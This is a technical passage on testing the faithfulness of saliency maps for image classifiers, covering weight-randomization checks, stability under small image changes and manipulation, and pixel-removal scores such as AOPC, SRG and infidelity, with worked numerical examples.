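The other cause is that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. Write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ the randomized upper part. If $\phi$ does not depend on some pixel, such as one on a smooth lake surface, then $f$ cannot depend on it either, and a faithful map should leave that pixel blank before and after randomization. Strongly active features also tend to keep outweighing weak ones. Binder and colleagues calculate the chance that a group of weakly active units outweighs a strongly active group when random weights combine them. For two groups of equal size and a tenfold difference in activity, their formula gives about 3%. Networks with skip connections preserve even more, because these connections carry a layer's input past it unchanged. After Binder and colleagues randomized one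 late layer of a ResNet-34, its 1,000 logits still correlated with the original ones, and the LRP map barely changed.

A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure when only the top layers are random, and a larger change is not always better. This argument does not justify methods whose maps are the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for two classes on an intact network, so the similarity could not be due to behaviour that survived randomization, and other methods produced clearly different maps from the same features. A good removal score does not contradict that finding, because if a photograph contains one object, a map that highlights the object for every class will still identify the right pixels to remove. Binder and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the removal test is imperfect, since it relies on unnatural images and its result changes with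 the values that replace the removed pixels.

They do not dispute that a map should depend on the weights. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization had an effect, and no longer to judge which method is better.

### Two repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test and released two new versions in the open-source toolkit Quantus. When they randomized the layers from the first upwards, all the methods responded faster and the differences between them shrank. Guided Backpropagation and positive-only LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected in the usual order, now responded clearly. This fits the earlier theory that those methods depend on the early layers. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after the first randomization in either order, so a collapse in accuracy does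 not guarantee that the network's internal features have changed.

The smooth version of the test reduces noise before comparing the maps. The tester makes $N$ copies of the image with slight random noise, computes a map of each copy from both networks, and compares the two averages:

$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{e}_i\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the trained network's map for copy $i$, $\hat{e}_i$ is the randomized network's map for the same copy, and $\rho$ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. Hedström and colleagues recommend $N = 50$ because results changed little with larger $N$.

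Averaging markedly raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods but hardly changed that of Guided Backpropagation or positive-only LRP. This supports Binder and colleagues' suspicion that noise had made the gradient-based methods score too well. But the largest SSIM gap between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for a small part of the gap. A method that returned only fresh noise centred on zero would still get an excellent score, because its two averages would be unrelated. Averaging over noisy copies also turns a gradient map into something close to a SmoothGrad map, so the smooth test partly evaluates a different method from the one the user intends to run.

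The efficient version drops the similarity measure. It compares how disorderly the map is before and after randomization of the entire network:

$$q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

To compute $\xi$, a program sorts the map's scores into $B$ bins (Hedström and colleagues used 100) and finds the share $p_i$ in each. $\xi$ is the entropy of these shares, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. If the entropy rises from 3.0 for the trained network to 3.6 for the randomized one, the test score is 0.2. The test assumes that a random network's output carries less information, so a faithful map of it should be less orderly. The test needs only two maps per image and doesn't require choosing an order in which to randomize the layers.

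Pure noise has about the same entropy before and after randomization, so it scores about zero and no longer gets the best result. An edge detector scores exactly zero. But entropy ignores where the scores are in the map. If randomization moved a highlight from the dog to the grass without changing its values, the test would not detect the change.

Hedström and colleagues applied the efficient test to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was best in every combination, and the rankings differed strongly from those of the original test. Guided Backpropagation moved above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Random maps, included as a control, ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings they still narrowly beat LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, which makes the ranking a poor basis for choosing between methods. Every method passed in the yes-or-no sense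 that Binder and colleagues recommend, because every map changed to some degree.

### Running the test and reading the result

A single randomization score hides too much to be useful. The disagreements above mostly disappear when the tester reports which layers were random, what happened to the signs and how the maps compare with simple controls. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Keep the signs for any method that gives them a meaning. Divide each map by the root mean square of its scores. Hedström and colleagues prefer this to rescaling by the minimum and maximum, which vary almost arbitrarily from method to method.
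2. Randomize the whole network, confirm that accuracy has fallen to chance, and compute the map for the same target class as before. Repeat with several random draws.
3. Restore the trained weights and randomize only the last layer. Then restore them again and randomize only the first. A method can respond to one and not to the other.
4. Report signed rank correlation and SSIM together, next to the scores of an edge detector and of random noise. For Integrated Gradients and other methods that multiply by the image, run the test without the multiplication as well.
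5. If the method involves chance, as SmoothGrad and RISE do, compute the map twice on the unchanged network. Randomization should alter the map by more than this.
6. On the trained network, choose images that contain two known objects and compare the maps for the two classes.

The fifth step detects a method that returns different noise on each run, but not the noisiness of a raw gradient, which is the same every time.

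The meaning of a failure depends on where it occurs. If the map stays the same when the last layer is randomized and when the tester asks for a different class, it cannot explain why the network chose one class over another. A doctor should not use it to ask why a scan received grade 3 and not grade 2. The map may still show which patterns the early layers pick up, which is enough for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where small local features already predict the disease and nothing in the image competes with them. If the maps fail only on images with a single object, the tester should try images with competing objects before rejecting the method, for the reason Yona and Greenfeld give. If SSIM stays high while signed correlation falls to zero, the outline comes from the image and only the signs depend on training, so displaying the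 map in absolute values removes the information that came from the trained weights.

Passing this test shows only that changing these layers changed the map by more than chance variation. It does not show that the network used the highlighted pixels, since a map can depend on every weight and still highlight the wrong ones. A lower SSIM after randomization also does not show that one method is more faithful than another, because noise lowers SSIM too.

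## Checking that the map is stable when the image and the prediction barely change

A map that passes the randomization test may still differ greatly between two images that look the same. To check for this, the tester leaves the network unchanged, alters the image so slightly that a person can't see the difference and the prediction stays the same, and compares the two maps. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) give the example of a doctor who might use a map to decide where to take a biopsy. The doctor would be troubled if the map highlighted a different area for an image that looked identical and had the same diagnosis.

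### Measuring the largest change

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined a score called max-sensitivity. It is the largest distance between the map of an image $x$ and the map of any image $y$ within a small radius $r$:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x)\|$$

Here $\Phi(f, x)$ is the map for network $f$ and image $x$. A high value means an unstable map.

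A program cannot try every image within the radius, so it tests a random sample. Yeh and colleagues made 50 copies of each image, randomly changing each pixel value by at most 0.1. They scaled every map to length 1 and recorded the largest distance between the original image's map and a copy's map. Two maps of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, and two unrelated ones are about 1.41 apart. On ImageNet, the largest distance averaged 0.93 for Integrated Gradients and 1.16 for gradient times input, and a distance of 1.16 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.33.

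The sampled figure is a lower bound, because the program may miss the worst image. Fifty random copies cover very little of a space with 150,528 dimensions, and deliberately chosen changes to the image alter the map far more than random ones.

Max-sensitivity also ignores the prediction. If an altered copy gets a different label, its map ought to change, so the tester should discard such copies. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, use a score that does this, relative output stability (ROS):

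$$\text{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\Phi(x) - \Phi(x')}{\Phi(x)} \right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x) - z(x')\|,\; \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The maximum covers only nearby images $x'$ with the same label, $z$ is the list of logits, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A lower score means a more stable map. If the relative change in the map is 0.5, the ratio is 5 when the logits move by 0.1 and 10 when they move by 0.05.

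### Recoding the image without changing any output

The same picture of a digit can be stored as pixel values from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested whether maps stay the same under such a shift. They added a constant to every input and cancelled its effect by adjusting the first layer's biases, which are the constants added to each neuron's weighted sum.

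Take the function $f(x) = 2x$ at $x = 1$. Shift the input by 1 and lower the bias by 2, which gives $2x - 2$ at $x = 2$:

| Quantity | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline fixed at 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline shifted from 0 to 1 | 2 | 2 |

Lowering a neuron's bias by $w^\top m$ cancels the effect of adding $m$ to its input. Kindermans and colleagues applied this to an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs. The original network and the one adjusted for shifted images both reached 98.3% accuracy. Gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, while gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gave different maps. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also gave identical maps, because that baseline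 shifted with the images. Adding SmoothGrad to a method did not change whether its maps stayed the same.

They then added a picture of a checkerboard to the digits. The checkerboard appeared in the maps from gradient times input and from Integrated Gradients with either baseline.

This is weaker evidence against Integrated Gradients than it looks. After the shift, the old baseline plus the checkerboard represents black, and a uniform dark image no longer does. With the shifted baseline, the method gives its original map. Users can avoid the failure by passing the baseline through the same preprocessing as the image. This fix doesn't work for gradient times input, because its implicit baseline is always zero.

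### Small image changes that redraw the map

Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that the compact network SqueezeNet classified correctly. They computed gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients maps before and after changing each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For all three methods, random changes left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. Changes optimized to disturb the map had a much larger effect. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the highlight moved to a cloud above the truck. The network's labels stayed the same, and its confidence did not change significantly. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to disturb.

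After a random change, a viewer would notice less difference than the 30% figure suggests. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 1,000 pixels are only 2% of the total, and their ranking can change while the highlight stays in place. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes left the overall shape of the map largely intact, while the optimized changes moved the highlight.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images to make their saliency maps match chosen targets. They tested six methods on VGG-16, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and LRP. For each method, they altered 100 randomly selected images, using another image's map as each target. The new maps closely resembled the targets, although the altered images looked almost the same as the originals. All the predicted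 labels stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. In one demonstration, the map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated". Three other networks gave comparable results.

The Guided Backpropagation map barely changed when Nie and colleagues altered the panda photograph to fool the classifier. It failed in Dombrowski and colleagues' test because they designed their alteration to change the map. A map that is stable under one kind of change may therefore be unstable under another.

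Both groups trace the problem to curvature. The images that produce exactly the same class score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. The more sharply the surface bends, the more a short step along it can turn the gradient, even though the score stays the same. For example, a step of 0.1 turns the perpendicular by 0.6 degrees on a circle of radius 10, but by 57 degrees on a circle of radius 0.1.

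For gradient maps scaled to length 1, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p, p_0)$$

where $h$ is the map, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby and $d$ is the distance between two images along the surface. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights. A ReLU has a kink with infinite curvature, so the proof replaces it with a smooth approximation called softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$. A smaller $\beta$ gives a gentler bend and a tighter limit on how much the map can change.

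The number of pixels matters too. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a single unit $S = g(w^\top x)$. A small change $\delta$ in the image changes each pixel's gradient by a proportion of roughly

$$\frac{w^\top \delta \; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

If every pixel can change by up to $\epsilon$, then $w^\top \delta$ can reach $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If the weights are equal and $w$ has length 1, $\sum_i |w_i|$ is $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ inputs, which is 28 for an MNIST digit and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. This fits their finding that maps were harder to disturb for CIFAR-10 images than for ImageNet images, which are much larger. But with a single unit, the perturbation multiplies every pixel's score by the same factor, so the normalized map does not change. Moving a highlight requires several units that respond differently.

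### Changing the network instead of the image

Someone who controls the network can change its maps without changing any image. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) describes how further training altered a network's maps while maintaining its accuracy. One version moved the highlights of Grad-CAM maps to a chosen location. The new maps might be correct if the training had also changed the network's reasoning, so the researchers used a removal test to check whether it had.

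A network's saliency maps can change even if its output on every realistic image stays exactly the same. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives the mathematical reason.

Realistic images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel arrays. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* proves that a function with fixed values on such a surface can have any derivatives at right angles to it. Suppose $x_2 = 0$ in every realistic image. The functions $x_1$ and $x_1 + 100x_2$ then agree on all realistic images, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 100)$. The second gradient accurately describes the effect of changing $x_2$, but $x_2$ never changes among realistic images.

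Logit gradients have a further weakness, which *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) sets out. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves all the softmax scores unchanged, on any image:

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Suppose the logits are $3x_1$ for "husky" and $x_1$ for "wolf". Adding $10x_2$ to both changes the husky gradient from $(3, 0)$ to $(3, 10)$, though no prediction changes. The paper concludes that a single class's logit gradient is meaningless on its own.

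*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. After the alteration, logit heatmaps highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the class, while softmax heatmaps did not change.

That alteration was deliberate, but ordinary training does not prevent a similar result. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax scores, so it does not penalize a large term shared by all the logits. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce the same outputs and softmax gradients but very different logit gradients. A tester can look for a shared term by comparing the logit map with the gradient of the difference between two logits, where any such term cancels.

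### Whether an unstable map is unfaithful

Shrikumar and colleagues showed with their sharp-cornered function that an accurate map can be unstable. A stable map can also be unfaithful. Yeh and colleagues point out that a map with the same scores for every image has a perfect max-sensitivity of zero, even though such a map explains nothing.

They also construct a jagged function of two inputs whose gradient changes direction abruptly between neighbouring points. At $(20, 11.9)$ the output is 16 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(20, 12.1)$ the output is 16.1 and the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Any accurate gradient map must therefore differ sharply between these points. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly argue that, in real networks, the maps for the original and altered images both correctly describe how the network responds to tiny changes, and that the network itself is fragile.

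The accurate gradient can still mislead someone interested in larger changes. At $(20, 11.9)$ it gives the second input a score of zero, yet raising that input to 15.9 raises the output by 2, to 18. Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives about $(0.5, 0.5)$, which predicts this rise correctly. Yeh and colleagues call the averaged map more faithful, which is true for changes of this size. For a change of 0.05 in the first input, however, the plain gradient is exact and the average predicts only half the effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accordingly describes the real conflict as one between accuracy at one image and accuracy averaged over its neighbourhood, not between stability and fidelity.

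The tester must therefore determine whether the network or the method caused the instability. For a gradient map, the tester can check the derivatives at both images by nudging a pixel in each and measuring the change in output. In the constant-shift test, the method is clearly responsible, because the network's response to every picture is unchanged. Yeh and colleagues also prove a limited link between instability and infidelity, their measure of how badly a map's scores predict changes in output. If a map varies much more than the function it explains, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby.

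### What smoothing and retraining cost

The simplest remedy is SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Yeh and colleagues prove that the averaged map's max-sensitivity is no higher than the average max-sensitivity of the individual maps. On ImageNet, averaging lowered max-sensitivity from 1.16 to 0.59 for gradient times input and from 0.93 to 0.48 for Integrated Gradients, without raising infidelity. On CIFAR-10, gradient times input stayed at 1.15. They used 200 noisy copies per map, with noise up to twice the radius of the stability test, so the averaged map takes much more computation and describes a wider neighbourhood around the image.

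Dombrowski and colleagues instead smooth the network, replacing its ReLUs with softplus units while computing the map, usually with $\beta$ around 1, and keeping the original network for predictions. Lowering $\beta$ recovered the original maps from manipulated images. The smoothed maps were also much harder to manipulate when the attack targeted them directly. Computing a smoothed map takes one forward and one backward pass, compared with the 10 to 50 that SmoothGrad typically needs. For a one-layer network, they prove that the smoothed map equals SmoothGrad's with a particular noise distribution and unlimited samples. However, the map describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction, so a user should at least confirm that both give the same class.

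Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. Each step finds the small image changes that most increase the classifier's error, then trains it to classify the changed images correctly. The aim is to make predictions stable. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) distinguishes stable predictions from stable maps but notes that some training losses produce both.

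Yeh and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST cut the max-sensitivity of gradient times input from 2.32 to 0.21. The first figure exceeds 2, the largest possible distance between maps of length 1, so the maps were evidently not scaled to length 1, and part of the drop may reflect smaller gradients. Their theoretical argument is also incomplete. They show that the adversarial loss lies below an upper bound that includes the size of the gradient and the curvature, but lowering the loss does not necessarily lower that bound.

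Bhusal and colleagues combined adversarial training with feature-map smoothing, which blurs the grids of learned features after the network's first block. They compared three versions of each network on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The ROS figures below are for gradient maps.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training plus smoothing |
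|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made maps more similar under random image noise, as measured by SSIM, and feature-map smoothing improved this further. But adversarial training worsened ROS on all three datasets, and smoothing only partly reversed this. Some of the worsening may come from how ROS is calculated. ROS divides by the change in the logits, which should be smaller in a network trained to resist small changes. It also divides by the pixel scores, and more of these were near zero because the maps were sparser. Either effect could raise ROS even if the maps changed no more than before.

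In the removal test that Bhusal and colleagues used, the retrained networks' maps mostly scored as well as those for ordinary networks, or better. Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST was an exception, falling from 0.32 to 0.28 with both changes. A more serious drawback is that retraining lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 10 percentage points on two datasets and nearly 30 on ImageNette. However, the retrained networks resisted adversarial changes better. Retraining is an option for someone still building a classifier, but it cannot explain a decision that an existing classifier has already made.

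Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students to rate gradient maps from the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On a five-point scale, the students' average trust in the classification was 2.02 for networks with ordinary training and 3.14 for those with adversarial training and smoothing, even though the latter made about twice as many errors on ordinary images.

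## Scoring a map by removing pixels

A removal test, also called pixel flipping, checks whether the highlighted pixels produced the prediction, which randomizing the weights or slightly changing the image doesn't show. A program replaces pixels in the order of their scores on the map and records how the network's output changes.

### The procedure

Many later tests build on the version that Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) set out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*:

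1. Compute the map for one class, usually the class the network predicts.
2. Divide the image into patches and score each patch, for example by averaging its pixels' scores.
3. Sort the patches from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Replace the first patch with a fill and record the output for the same class. Replace the second patch too, record again, and continue to the last patch or a chosen stopping point.
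5. Average the drops in output.

This order is most relevant first, or MoRF. Working up from the lowest score is least relevant first, or LeRF. Samek and colleagues summarize the MoRF curve by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For one image it is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[ f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right]$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals and $L$ is the number of removals. The tester then averages over many images.

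Suppose an image has four patches and the network's output is

$$f = 0.1 + 0.5A + 0.2B + 0.1C + 0D$$

where each letter is 1 while its patch is visible and 0 after its removal. The intact image scores 0.9. Map 1 ranks the patches A, B, C, D, which matches their real effects. Map 2 wrongly puts C first and ranks them C, A, B, D.

| Map and order | Intact | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | AOPC |
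|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, MoRF | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| Map 2, MoRF | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Map 1, LeRF | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| Map 2, LeRF | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.34 |

The drops in the first row are 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, which average 0.56. A good map has a high AOPC in MoRF order, because the output falls sharply early on, and a low AOPC in LeRF order, because the output stays high until the end. Map 1 has the better score in both orders.

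### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two related scores along with their masking method in *RISE*. One of them, deletion, removes pixels in MoRF order and takes the area under the class-probability curve, so lower is better. With the same fill and the same steps, the deletion score equals the original output minus the AOPC. Map 1 gets 0.9 − 0.56 = 0.34 and map 2 gets 0.44.

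Insertion starts from an empty canvas and adds pixels, most important first, so a higher average output is better. Map 1 produces outputs of 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.66, and map 2 averages 0.56. The images are the same as in LeRF but in reverse order, because adding A first produces the same pictures as removing A last. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) notes a similar reversal in tests on text. In *RISE* the symmetry is only approximate, because deletion replaces pixels with a constant value while insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image. The choice of fill can reverse a ranking of methods.

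Deletion therefore favours maps that give the highest ranks to pixels necessary for the classifier's output, while insertion favours maps whose few top-ranked pixels are enough to produce the class.

### A random order as the control

An AOPC of 0.46 means little by itself, because removing patches in any order eventually lowers the output. In the example, removing them in random order lowers the output by an average of 0.2 per step, a quarter of the total drop of 0.8, which gives an expected AOPC of 0.40. Map 1 scores 0.16 above this baseline, and map 2 only 0.06 above it.

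Samek and colleagues plotted their results relative to a random order for this reason. They tested 5,040 images from each of three datasets. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three, followed by deconvolution, an older relative of Guided Backpropagation. Several of them had invented LRP, though they point out that the test doesn't use LRP's rule for sharing out the class score. Gradient maps did worse than the random order on SUN397, a set of scene photographs, which their low score alone would not have shown. With the same network, they at first did clearly better than random on MIT Places. The network had been trained on MIT Places, and Samek and colleagues suggest that its gradients were less meaningful on the unfamiliar photographs.

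*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also treats random pixel selection as a lower bound and reports each method's distance from it. Random removal has to use the same patches, fill and number of steps as removal guided by the maps.

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) showed that the random curve also limits how well a test can tell maps apart. If random removal destroys the prediction so fast that the area under its curve is 0.1, a map can improve on that area by at most 0.1 in MoRF order but by up to 0.9 in LeRF order. If the random curve stays high, there is more room for improvement in MoRF order than in LeRF order. Across the paper's experiments, the gap between methods grew with the area under the random curve in MoRF order (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank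 with it in LeRF order (−0.92).

Their remedy, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), adds the improvement over random in both orders. The random term cancels, which leaves the area between the two curves:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{AOPC}_{\text{MoRF}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{LeRF}}$$

Map 1 scores 0.56 − 0.24 = 0.32 and map 2 scores 0.46 − 0.34 = 0.12. A random map scores zero on average. These figures use averages that divide by the number of steps plus one. Blücher and colleagues divide by the number of steps, which would give 0.40 and 0.15, so SRG values from different programs are not always comparable.

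They ranked standard methods on 100 ImageNet photographs under 40 setups, which combined four patch counts, five fills and two networks. MoRF gave 17 different rankings, LeRF gave 23 and SRG gave seven. The SRG rankings differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the setups was 0.0110 with the MoRF gain and 0.0005 with SRG. But agreement between setups does not prove that the ranking is right, and *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found that the agreement did not fully hold with more methods and fills.

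### When evidence overlaps or works only in combination

In the four-patch example, LeRF adds no information. Each patch contributes a fixed amount, so the two AOPC values of any map add up to the total drop of 0.8, and a map that does well in one order does equally well in the other. Blücher and colleagues cite a proof that both orders have the same best ranking for any such additive function. For real networks, which are not additive, a correct map can score badly.

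Suppose that either of two patches is enough, as when a photograph shows two dogs:

$$f = 0.1 + 0.7\max(A, B) + 0.1C + 0D$$

A map that ranks patches A and B first identifies both pieces of evidence, but removing A alone doesn't change the classifier's score because B is still visible. If the tester stops after one patch, this map's AOPC is zero, which is lower than the AOPC of the random order or of a map that ranks the minor patch C first.

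Now suppose the network needs both patches, so that $AB$ replaces $\max(A, B)$. Removing A alone destroys most of the score, and ranking B last doesn't hurt a map's result in MoRF order. Here are both cases with all four patches removed, for a map that ranks A and B first and a map that ranks B last.

| Classifier | Ranking | MoRF AOPC (higher is better) | LeRF AOPC (lower is better) | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
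| Either A or B is enough | A, B, C, D | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Either A or B is enough | A, C, D, B | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Both A and B are needed | A, B, C, D | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Both A and B are needed | A, C, D, B | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The map that omits B scores better in LeRF order when the evidence is redundant, and in MoRF order when the evidence works only in combination. In each case it leads by only 0.02 and loses by much more in the other order, so SRG ranks the complete map higher both times. This is a better argument for SRG than the consistency of its rankings, although results on two small functions don't establish how SRG behaves on a deep network.

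Overlapping evidence probably affects real scores too. Samek and colleagues found that the methods beat the random order by much less on scene photographs than on ImageNet's object photographs. They attribute the difference to cluttered scenes having evidence almost everywhere. A low AOPC on such images may be due more to the images than to the maps.

No single ranking can fully describe these functions, because the importance of B depends on whether A is still present. *Towards Symbolic XAI* instead scores logical combinations of the presence and absence of features, and attributes its good removal results on text to this approach.

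### Scores that use the size of the values

AOPC, deletion, insertion and SRG use only the order of the patches. If one map gives patch A a value of 0.5 and another gives it 500, both maps get the same result as long as they rank the patches in the same order. Two other scores compare the map's values with the changes in output.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) defined faithfulness correlation in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. The program draws random sets $S$ of a fixed number of pixels or patches, replaces each set, and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the map's scores $\phi_i$ over the set:

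$$\text{FC} = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\Big( \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\;\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}) \Big)$$

It is 1 if the drops rise in exact proportion to the summed scores, whatever the scale.

Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, compares the actual sizes. For a random change $I$ to the image, the map predicts a drop of $I^\top \phi$, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

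$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[ \big( I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I)) \big)^2 \right]$$

A lower score is better. The additive four-patch function shows how the scores differ. The correlation and infidelity below come from removing one patch at a time.

| Scores for A, B, C, D | MoRF AOPC | Faithfulness correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5, 2, 1, 0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 6.08 |
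| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.035 |

The second map is the first multiplied by ten. It scores better than the last map, which has the patches in the wrong order, on AOPC and the correlation, but far worse on infidelity. A tester should therefore not compute infidelity on maps that software has rescaled for display.

Infidelity can also penalize methods that multiply by the input, because it multiplies the map by the change in the input. For example, if $f(x) = 3x$ and $x = 2$, removing the input by setting it to 0 lowers the output by 6. The gradient is 3, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct 6. Gradient times input is already 6, so multiplying it by 2 again gives 12. Yeh and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of map and recommend comparing them separately.

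Which method has the lowest infidelity depends largely on the random changes the tester chooses. Yeh and colleagues prove that if each change alters one pixel by a tiny amount, the gradient has the lowest possible infidelity. If each change sets one pixel to zero, an occlusion map does. If the only change replaces the whole image with a baseline, all methods whose scores add up to the total difference in the classifier's output, including Integrated Gradients, are equally good. For photographs, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours are still visible.

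In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that infidelity can prefer one explanation while a removal score prefers another for the same prediction. They argue that most such conflicts arise because the scores test different claims, not because of measurement error. A map can mean that the output depends on the highlighted pixels, that those pixels are enough to produce it, or that its values predict the size of each change in the output. On this view, the tester should choose a score based on what the map will be used to claim. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether cropping out a watermark would change the decision needs a MoRF test rather than an insertion score.

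### Patch size, steps and stopping point

Removing single pixels, the smallest possible patches, creates specks that may themselves disturb the network. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included random maps in a pixel-flipping test and found that both isolated pixels and lost information lower the output. A speckled map can therefore score better because it is speckled. Larger patches reduce this problem but blur the map. Dividing a 224-pixel-wide photograph into 25 squares makes each about 45 pixels wide, and the map's detail within each square is averaged out.

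Blücher and colleagues found that the number of patches was among the settings most closely linked to whether a ranking agreed with the most common ranking. Patch shape had the least effect on the random curve, so they advise against using elaborate segmentation.

Averaging within patches also makes it important whether scores keep their signs. With 25 patches, gradient times input had an SRG of 0.05 with signed scores and 0.19 with absolute values, probably because positive and negative scores inside a large patch cancel. For Integrated Gradients, the choice hardly mattered (0.23 against 0.24). Taking absolute values would have hidden the effect of training in the randomization test, so the better setting can differ between checks.

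Removing pixels in more steps gives a finer curve but takes longer to compute. Samek and colleagues removed 100 patches of 9 by 9 pixels, one at a time, and repeated everything ten times because their fill was random. Two configurations took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method for Image Explanations* (2024) computed SRG from ten equally spaced points on each curve, for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With steps of 10%, the first step removes about 5,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 image, so the order in which a map ranks its top 5,000 pixels doesn't affect the result. In the four-patch example, removing two patches at a time cuts the gap between the maps from 0.10 to 0.03.

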